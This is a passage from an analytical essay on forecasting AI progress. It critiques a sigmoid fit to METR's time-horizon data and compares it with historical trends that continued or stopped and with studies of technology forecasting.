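Knowing the growth rate can also help, though Sandberg and colleagues offer weaker evidence for this than it first appears. They took five noisy points from before the inflection of a curve with a ceiling of 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate. But they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so a forecaster with no data would have guessed 1.

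A team that fits a sigmoid to METR's time-horizon data without outside knowledge of the ceiling has to estimate it from the shape of the curve.

### The Wharton sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. This is the Wharton paper that Alexander criticized. The machine-learning conference ICML lists a 2026 version as a position paper titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

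METR had considered a sigmoid in its original study but, according to Ge and colleagues, ruled out an early plateau because its fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own sigmoid to 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. If that was right, the time horizon was still rising, but by fewer minutes each month.

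Two groups fitted sigmoids to versions of the same series, and one put the bend far in the future while the other put it in the past, as one would expect if the data contain little information about the bend. The Wharton date is also close to the end of the data, as in the simulated epidemic, though a real bend in June 2025 would have produced the same result.

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but their inflection date of 6 June implies one. The models released on either side of that date, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes at the inflection, and its ceiling must be about twice that, or 200 minutes. The table gives METR's values around that time in minutes, with uncertainty ranges in brackets. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and the Wharton fit used the older set.

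| Model | Released | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

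Claude Opus 4.5 is missing from the Wharton list, and the paper doesn't mention it. By the end of January, before the paper appeared, METR had published its best estimate for the model, 289 minutes, which is well above the implied ceiling. The omission matters less because the range for Opus 4.5 starts at 110 minutes, so that result alone couldn't refute a ceiling of 200.

The same wide ranges make the fit less reliable. The four models from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max largely determine where the curve bends, yet any value between 81 and 165 minutes lies within all four of their ranges. The uncertainty about growth is smaller than these ranges suggest, because models tested on the same tasks are easier to compare. But four such measurements are a weak basis for saying that growth had begun to slow.

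### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The Wharton paper reports squared errors of about 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. A reader could easily conclude from the squared errors that the sigmoid fits the data twelve times better.

The comparison is misleading because the two groups fitted their curves to different targets. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizon in minutes. On that scale, overestimating GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds 29 to the total squared error, while the same mistake for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 30,000, so the last few models determine nearly all of the total. The sigmoid does well on this measure because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise that error, whereas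 METR fitted its line to get the ratios right across all seven years.

Ge and colleagues also tried a more flexible exponential model, with separate terms for two sources of progress. METR's simple exponential is a special case of it, so the flexible version should fit at least as well. But it scored 2,875, more than eight times worse, because they fitted it to pass and fail results on individual tasks and scored it in minutes.

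They acknowledge in their limitations section that the comparison "is not fair". They also note that they scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them. This favours curves with more adjustable parameters, and the sigmoid has three while the exponential has two. A logarithmic scale is more natural for judging whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth means a constant ratio from one period to the next.

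### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation of why the trend might look exponential and then stop. They divide a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes from such things as the model's size and training data. Reasoning ability comes from training it to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Their model is, in simplified form,

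time horizon = *c* × base × (1 + *g* × reasoning)

where *c* and *g* are constants, and base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, the older source of progress was already slowing when reasoning took over, and reasoning would soon slow too.

They support the idea with a theorem about any number of sigmoids. Let σ be the standard logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and multiply *n* copies of it with inflection points at times *α*, 2*α* and so on up to *nα*, where *α* is at least 2. The theorem says that the product *f* goes through three phases:

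- Up to time 0, *f*(*x*) is proportional to *e*^(*nx*), to within a factor of five.
- Between time 0 and the last inflection point, *f*(*x*) is roughly exp(−(*α*/2)(*n* − *x*/*α*)²).
- After the last inflection point, *f*(*x*) stays between 1/4 and 1.

The proof works because each sigmoid is nearly exponential long before its inflection point and nearly constant long after it. Multiplying exponentials adds their growth rates, so the growth rate of the product is roughly proportional to the number of sigmoids that haven't yet levelled off. Suppose three technologies would each double AI's ability once a year on its own. Together they double it every four months. The doubling time rises to six months when the first levels off and to a year when the second does, and growth stops when the third does.

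The theorem doesn't match METR's series very well. Its growth rate falls at each stage and never rises, but METR's doubling time has become shorter. The Wharton team's fitted model can speed up, because the "1 +" in its formula keeps reasoning from contributing much until reasoning is large. The theorem leaves that term out, so it can't explain the recent acceleration.

The theorem shows that a product of finitely many sigmoids must level off, but limiting the number of sigmoids amounts to assuming that no further technology arrives. Ge and colleagues write that a plateau without new breakthroughs is "baked into" their model, and they leave the likelihood of another breakthrough to people who know the field. Extrapolators who believe in successive S-curves could accept the whole analysis and still expect another curve.

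### The models that came next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the Wharton paper. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the model's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, more than three times the implied ceiling. The later Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling.

These values come from METR's newer tasks, so the ceiling must be adjusted before they can be compared with it. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks, the largest increase for any model it re-estimated. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6 is still above that when only the tasks METR has kept private are counted, which lowers its horizon to 431 minutes. METR warns about horizons as long as Mythos's, but the Mythos figure would have to be three times too high to fit under the adjusted ceiling.

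Opus 4.6's horizon was far above both the sigmoid and the exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticizing. If the horizon had grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, it would have reached only about 230 minutes by February.

The model with two sigmoids did not fail in the same way. Ge and colleagues report that its projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, so earlier results can't distinguish the two. METR's November update still described rapid improvement. This counts somewhat against a plateau, but growth in hours per month is fastest at an inflection point, so a slowdown from June 2026 would take time to show. If no slowdown appears, a defender of the model could say that a new breakthrough must have occurred. The model would be easier to test if Ge and colleagues had said in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

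### Whether the Wharton team made a forecast

Alexander ranks the paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and says that the team "predicted" the likely future path of AI capabilities. His essay omits Ge and colleagues' stated goal, which was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that existing forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. It also omits that they called continued exponential improvement "a plausible viewpoint" that people should take into account.

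The disclaimer doesn't cover every claim in the paper. The abstract says that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons" and that the inflection point "has already passed". The conclusion describes growth as "plateauing or possibly linear". These are claims about what had already happened by early 2026, and the next few results were strong evidence against them. Alexander is right that the team misidentified a sigmoid, but wrong to present its curve as a confident prediction.

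Their argument about fragility could still hold even though their curve failed. To show that a forecast is fragile, a critic needs a rival curve that fits the same data but predicts a different future. A curve with a ceiling near 200 minutes was a poor choice, because the best estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have made a stronger argument. It would have been almost indistinguishable from an exponential in February 2026, and would have remained so for at least another year at a doubling time of four months.

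### Whether better statistics would help

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the argument about fragility more carefully. It estimates each AI system's ability from its task results, much as one might estimate a pupil's ability from exam answers, and allows for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length. It then compares four ways ability might change over time. All four fit METR's results about equally well but lead to very different forecasts for the time horizon.

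| Growth of the time horizon | Average date for one month | Average date for 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Someone involved in METR's work suggested in a reply that results going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or something slightly faster. The writer added those results, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The power law could have turned out slower than exponential, but the data favoured a faster one. This gives extrapolators some evidence against a gradual slowdown that is already under way, but not against a ceiling further ahead.

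Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted each curve to results up to a certain date, scored it on results from the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. A curve therefore couldn't score well just by fitting past data closely. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The best description was usually a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test in which systems get only five attempts and no outside tools.

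This is evidence against an inflection in June 2025, because if the doubling time is getting shorter, the horizon must be gaining more minutes each month than the month before. But none of the eight candidate curves Epoch AI compared had a ceiling. The slowest was steady growth, which for the time horizon means an exponential. The comparison could therefore show that progress had accelerated, but not whether a ceiling was near.

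Better statistics also can't remove the uncertainty in METR's own measurements, which is greatest for the newest models. METR's task set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so few are hard enough for the best systems. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks make METR's curve of success rates shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks.

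Other reasonable ways of drawing the curve lower recent time horizons by up to 35%. A logistic curve falls 35% below its early exponential trend about a third of the way to its ceiling. If the correction applies mainly to the newest models, the choice of method could hide a bend of that size or create the appearance of one. Random error in the estimated task lengths may inflate the highest values by a similar amount, though METR can't rule out any correction from 0 to 60%.

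### What a straight line rules out

Steady exponential growth rules out some ceilings. Suppose the time horizon initially doubled every four months and is now 16 hours, at most 35% below where that growth rate would have put it. If the curve is logistic, 16 hours is at most 35% of the ceiling, so the ceiling must be at least about 46 hours.

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 45 hours in six months and 1,024 hours in two years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 46 hours, it will reach 28 hours in six months and 44 in two years. The six-month forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, but the two-year forecasts differ by a factor of 23, or about six months' work compared with little more than a week's. If the damping starts abruptly, as in the example with three ceilings, 46 hours is no longer the lower limit for the ceiling.

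METR's series can't establish a doubter's claim that a bend is coming or an extrapolator's claim that the ceiling is far away, even though the series shows no bend so far.

Doubters can avoid this problem by predicting a bend from its cause instead of from the shape of the curve. Another post on LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, does this. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, will by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Presumably, companies can expand this training very quickly while it is a small part of the total. Going from 1% of the total to 50% would be a fiftyfold increase, but after that, the training could grow little faster than the total budget.

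This forecast is for a change of pace, not a ceiling, and it could be wrong. But people can check it against spending figures without waiting for the curve to bend. If reinforcement learning already takes up half of the computing budget and the time horizon is still growing tenfold a year, the explanation is wrong.

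## How often past trends continued, and how often experts called the end too soon

Forecasters can't tell from the shape of METR's curve where it will end, but they can look at what happened to other curves that had risen or fallen steadily for years. Alexander cites UN birth-rate projections, solar power forecasts and the Wharton paper as cases where experts expected a trend to flatten and it didn't. But some equally impressive trends did stop, often to the surprise of people who had extended them.

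### Ends that experts called too soon

The solar forecasts that Alexander attributes to a "World Energy Organization" come from the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes a well-known chart of them by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year, the IEA's main scenario projected that annual solar installations would stay at about their current level. When installations rose instead, the next edition projected another flat line from the higher figure. The 2018 edition projected that annual additions would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added roughly 100 gigawatts in 2018 and about 600 in 2024.

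The IEA can reply that these were scenarios showing the effects of existing and announced policies, not forecasts. But governments kept adopting stronger policies, so anyone who used the scenarios as forecasts made the same mistake every year. Between 2020 and 2022, the agency raised its forecast of renewable energy growth by 76% in a separate series of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*.

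UN demographers made a similar mistake with birth rates. They generally assumed that very low rates would level off or recover, but in several countries the rates kept falling. South Korea's went from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly. The demographers had good reason to expect some flattening, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, but that limit was of very little help in predicting when it would happen.

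Forecasts of peak oil have a more mixed record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert fitted bell-shaped curves to oil production, which assumes that the total ever extracted follows a logistic curve. He expected US output to peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it did peak in 1970. In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère used similar reasoning to predict that world conventional oil production would start to decline within about ten years. Conventional production has grown little since the mid-2000s, but companies learned to extract oil from shale, and total world output rose from roughly 75 million barrels a day to around 100 million. US output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. The geologists had estimated the supply of conventional oil fairly well but underestimated what would replace it.

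### Life expectancy, where both sides were wrong

Demographers have been proposing limits to life expectancy for about a century. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the ultimate limit at 64.75 years, when American life expectancy was about 57. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, point out that life expectancy for non-Maori women in NewZealand had already reached 65.93 in 1921. They also collected the limits other experts had proposed since Dublin. Those proposed up to 1990 were exceeded an average of five years after publication, though some of the more recent ones still stood. Roser (2020), in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, has redrawn their chart, which shows the proposed limits as short horizontal lines and the actual trend rising past them.

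The highest national life expectancy for women rose by almost three months a year for 160 years, from a little over 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. Oeppen and Vaupel argued that if a maximum were close, the rise should be slowing, and it was not. They thought it reasonable to expect the trend to continue, which would take the record to 100 in about six decades.

The rise in life expectancy has since slowed. The earlier trend would have reached about 90 years by 2023, but life expectancy for Japanese women that year was only about 87. The critique *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* questions whether the earlier rise was as steady as it looked. It argues that the pace depended on the cause of the improvement, and that progress against heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than progress against infections had.

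In 1990 the public-health researcher Jay Olshansky and his colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years unless there was a breakthrough against ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. In 2024 Olshansky led a study of the longest-lived populations. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes its findings that gains had slowed since 1990 and that the share of people surviving to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men. According to Smithsonian magazine, Olshansky said the result was "exactly as we had predicted", which was true of the slowdown but not of his numerical limit.

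The size of the slowdown depends on the comparison. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* puts the average gain in these populations at six and a half years since 1990. Over three decades, that is about 2.2 years per decade, not far below Oeppen and Vaupel's 2.5, although their figure covers only women in whichever country was leading. The average alone would not have shown that a long trend was ending, and the stronger evidence is that gains shrank during the period.

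Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, it rose by 0.46 years per birth year from 1900 to 1938. Most people born between 1939 and 2000 are still alive, so the researchers had to forecast their future death rates. All six forecasting methods gave gains that were 37% to 52% smaller for this later group.

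Forecasters had underestimated life expectancy before, so Andrade and colleagues checked whether they were repeating the mistake. They applied five of the methods to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose death rates were already known, and some of the forecasts were too low. For the leading countries, the typical error was 13% to 79% of the slowdown the same method now forecasts, so bias could explain much of the slowdown under the worst method but little under the best. A stronger reason to believe the forecast slowdown is that more than half of it comes from deaths before the age of five, which have already been recorded. Falling child mortality once added a great deal to life expectancy, but so few children now die in these countries that it can't add much more.

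Experts who predicted a ceiling were usually proved wrong within a few years, but people who extrapolated the trend were also proved wrong within about two decades. Under Lindy's law, a 160-year-old trend would have had only an 11% chance of ending that soon.

### Trends that stopped

Alexander's account of the airspeed record, in which progress ended when ramjets reached their limit, is wrong about the engines. The SR-71 Blackbird, the American spy plane that set the record of 3,530 km/h in 1976, had turbojets. A turbojet has a compressor, while a ramjet relies on its own speed to compress the incoming air. At high speed, the Blackbird's engines sent some of the air around the last stages of the compressor, so they worked partly like ramjets. Even so, the Blackbird flew at little more than three times the speed of sound, and ramjets can work at five or six times.

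The mistake matters because an engineer who predicted the record from the limits of ramjets, as Alexander suggests, would have put it much too high, and the economist in Alexander's example would have made the better forecast. Heat limited the Blackbird's speed, and no government wanted to pay for a faster crewed jet, especially once satellites and missiles could do much of the same work.

Extrapolating the speed record for jets would have produced a badly wrong forecast. The record rose from about 975 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have passed 100,000 km/h by now, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

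Growth in processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a computer chip takes each second, stopped more abruptly. Intel's chips went from 5 million steps a second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every two years and nine months. In 2004 Intel cancelled a chip that would have reached 4 billion, because faster chips were becoming too hot. Another 20 years of the old trend would have brought speeds to nearly 600 billion, but the fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 billion. Someone applying Lindy's law in 2004 would have given the 26-year-old trend a 93% chance of lasting at least two more years.

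Chips kept improving after 2004 because engineers kept fitting more transistors onto them. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted an exponential to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The counts for the next four years all fell within the forecast range. Whether chip progress continued after 2004 therefore depends on which measure one chose beforehand.

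### The population curve that reached infinity

In 1960 three engineers at the University of Illinois published an extrapolation that was absurd on its face and fitted the past extremely well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population, covering nearly 2,000 years, and fitted the formula

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* the year. Since 0.99 is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time remaining until 2026.87 halves. It becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. The fit put an uncertainty of five and a half years on that date, and the curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7%.

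They also had an explanation. In most species, crowding increases competition and slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. But people can communicate and work together, so von Foerster and colleagues suggested that a larger population would be better at overcoming natural limits and would grow faster. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, then

growth of *N* = *N*² / *K*

and the solution is *N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*), which is infinite at time *t*₀. They showed that the method would have worked in the past, too. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the same date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

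They were partly joking, since they predicted that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. But they used the curve to argue seriously for controlling population growth. The table compares the curve with UN estimates.

| Year | The 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
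| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The slowdown in population growth that Gregory Lewis cited began within ten years of the paper, as people had fewer children. Under Lindy's law, a trend that had lasted almost 2,000 years had about a 0.5% chance of ending so soon. Yet the total population stayed close to the curve for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Anyone checking only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well a quarter of a century after the trend had ended.

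Alexander wrote an essay about this example, which the SSC Podcast (2019) carried. The example is awkward for extrapolators because the trend bent even though von Foerster and colleagues had a long record, a close fit and a mechanism. It is also awkward for doubters who had expected growth to run into a shortage of resources, because neither famine nor lack of space caused the bend.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

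The examples above don't show whether doubters are usually wrong or whether trends usually stop, because people remember these cases for being surprising. A study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the IEA badly underestimated solar power but that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The accurate projections attracted little attention, although the solar chart became famous.

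Counting forecasts instead of trends makes people who doubt a long trend look worse. Suppose a trend lasts 30 years, and every year someone predicts that it will end within five. The first 25 predictions are wrong and the last five are right. Someone who predicts each year that it will last at least five more years is right 25 times and wrong five times. The score of 25 to 5 reflects only the length of the trend, which we already knew when we chose it as an example. If the trend lasts six years, the doubter is right five times and wrong once.

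The solar forecasts are also closer to one mistake than to a dozen independent ones, because the IEA made much the same assumption each time. To estimate how often trends continue, researchers have to choose the trends without looking at how they ended, make forecasts from each one by a fixed rule, and count every result.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

The closest thing to such a count covers the cost of technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered data on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. They used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both costs and production. Like Epoch AI in its test of AI progress, they used hindcasting, which means fitting formulas to data up to some past date and scoring their forecasts of later years.

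"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison.

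Moore's law and Wright's law perform about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If costs fall 20% with every doubling of total production, and total production grows 40% a year, production doubles about every two years and costs fall about 10% a year, as Moore's law would predict. If production growth slowed to 20% a year, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall by less than 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. The data contain few cases like this, so they can't show which law to trust if the effort behind a trend slows. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

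Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew at a fairly regular rate the further ahead they forecast. As an example, they used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity for homes. Their formula gave 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and nearly 30 times the bottom for 2030.

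Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow and how fast. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's value = last year's value + average change + a random shock

The shocks accumulate, because a technology that has a bad year starts the next year from a worse position. A forecaster also has to estimate the average change from a limited number of years, and any error in that estimate grows with every year of the forecast. If the forecaster uses the last *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the average squared error, in units of the squared yearly noise, is

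(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* comes from the accumulated shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated average. The square root of the whole expression gives a typical error, in multiples of one year's noise.

| Years ahead | Using the last 5 changes | Using the last 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

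Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, from 53 technologies. Errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, as the formula predicts, but were about 1.4 times as large because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to cluster. After allowing for this, they could state how reliable a forecast was. They expected solar panels to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, but gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

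Their results favour extrapolators over short and medium periods. Some trends broke, and the hindcasts include those failures, but the breaks weren't common or large enough to make the method useless. They found no significant tendency for progress to be slower or faster than the trend up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few of their series were long enough to test this. These results support assuming by default that a technology will keep improving at its recent average rate for about a decade, with a margin of error that soon becomes very wide. They don't support expecting a trend to change just because it has lasted a long time.

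One reason to be careful about applying this to AI is that Farmer and Lafond used hindsight to choose their sample. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, such as nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This was sensible for a study of improving technologies, but it could have removed a technology that improved at first and then got worse, along with its failed forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that other changes to the sample made little difference.

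AI is also improving faster than any technology in the study. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's time horizon more than triples every year. The fastest technology in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year with very large fluctuations, and faster technologies had noisier trends. The study covers costs, whereas the time horizon measures what a system can do.

Experts don't necessarily do better than a fitted line. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts and the extrapolations all tended to underestimate how far costs would fall, which counts against cautious experts but also against the idea that extrapolators are naturally too optimistic.

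### When flattening a trend improves the forecast

Researchers who study business and economic forecasting reached a different conclusion. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a method that assumes a trend will gradually weaken. If the latest value is *l* and the trend adds *b* each period, an ordinary forecast for *h* periods ahead is *l* + *hb*. Gardner and McKenzie replaced this with

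*l* + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*h*) × *b*

where *φ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *φ* is 0.9, the trend adds 0.9*b* in the first period, 0.81*b* in the second, and so on. However far ahead the forecaster looks, the total never exceeds 9*b*. If *φ* is 1, the trend continues at full strength.

They tested the method on 1,001 series from a competition between forecasting methods organised by Spyros Makridakis. Damping improved accuracy, especially further ahead, where ordinary trend lines tended to overshoot. It also did well in a later competition with 3,003 series, and forecasters now often use it as a standard a new method has to beat.

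This supports a default forecast that the trend will continue but weaken, not that progress is about to stop. For a curve like METR's, a forecaster would apply the damping to the logarithm of the time horizon. If the time horizon is 16 hours and has been doubling every seven months, and *φ* is 0.9 per year, the damped forecast for two years ahead is about 120 hours, compared with 170 for the full trend. The choice of default matters much more over ten years, when the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100.

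The competitions used mostly business, industrial and economic data, such as sales and production, and the series were not chosen to track fast-improving technologies. Sales trends often reflect a temporary boom, so it makes sense that they fade. Gardner and McKenzie also estimated *φ* separately for each series, and a strong, steady trend can give a value close to 1. A doubter can therefore cite their work as a good argument for damping an average trend, but it is a weaker argument for damping METR's, which has shown no sign of fading. Farmer and Lafond's sample is closer to AI, and their finding of slightly slower progress after 11 years is consistent with damping too mild to notice for a decade.

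### Whether past gains on AI tests predict future ones

The May 2022 LessWrong post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* used language model results on dozens of individual tasks to test whether a large improvement from a small model to a medium one predicted another from the medium model to a large one. The correlation was close to zero in comparisons involving Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, among others.

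Commenters blamed the data. Some tasks had only about 100 questions, so luck could move scores by several points, and some of the small models were barely better than guessing. The writer replied that pure noise should produce a negative correlation, since a lucky score for the medium model inflates the gain up to that model and shrinks the next one. One commenter answered that a correlation of zero might therefore mean there was just enough real momentum to cancel out the noise.

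The finding, even if right, is about which tasks will improve next. Average scores across all the tasks still rose as models grew. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index are also averages of a kind, so they can be much more predictable than their parts. But someone who extrapolates progress on one skill from two or three models has little evidence for the forecast.

### Forecasts by people who expected AI to slow

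In March 2022, Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, about the technique behind modern AI, including language models. He argued that making models bigger would not give them real understanding or make them reliable, and that researchers would have to combine them with older methods that manipulate symbols. Within a month, Google announced the language model PaLM and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 in March 2023.

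The title was wrong as a forecast of what AI would be able to do. Marcus can fairly point out that much of the essay was about reliability, and that language models still invent facts. In early 2024 he also correctly predicted that the year would bring no great advance over GPT-4 and no solution to the problem of invented facts. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

A better test is a set of questions fixed in advance. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, so progress they expected to take nearly four years took less than one. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, the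 benchmark of exam questions. They were about right on recognising actions in videos and too optimistic on resisting deliberately misleading images.

Progress on the MATH benchmark was faster than the trend implied, so it should not count as a success for extrapolation. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, extrapolated from the models of 2021 and concluded that simply making models larger would be an impractical way to do well on it. The forecasters who expected slow progress were therefore in line with the trend. Minerva beat the trend partly because Google trained the model on a large amount of scientific and mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning.

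In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, to forecast AI progress. When the institute checked the answers in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated that progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark scores suggested that the typical expert on a newer panel was still underestimating progress.

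In November 2024, several news organisations reported that AI companies were seeing smaller gains from their usual method of training larger models on more data. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a smaller improvement than its predecessor had been. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and longtime advocate of larger models, as saying that results from this kind of training had plateaued. In December, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier systems on difficult mathematics and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found the improvement modest.

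The reporters seem to have been right about what they described, but some readers wrongly concluded that AI as a whole was slowing. People who doubted that oil production could keep growing had made the same mistake when they treated the limits of conventional wells as the limits of all production.

These results are good evidence that forecasters were too cautious about AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2025, but they don't show that doubters will be wrong next time. The forecasts all cover roughly the same few years, in which AI improved faster than most people expected, so a single run of fast progress could have made all of them wrong together. The forecasts therefore count as little more than one case in judging the general reliability of people who expect trends to slow.

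### Forecasts by people who expected AI to keep accelerating

The best-documented forecast in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It describes AI progress month by month, with progress speeding up as AI systems take over more AI research. In early 2026 the authors estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

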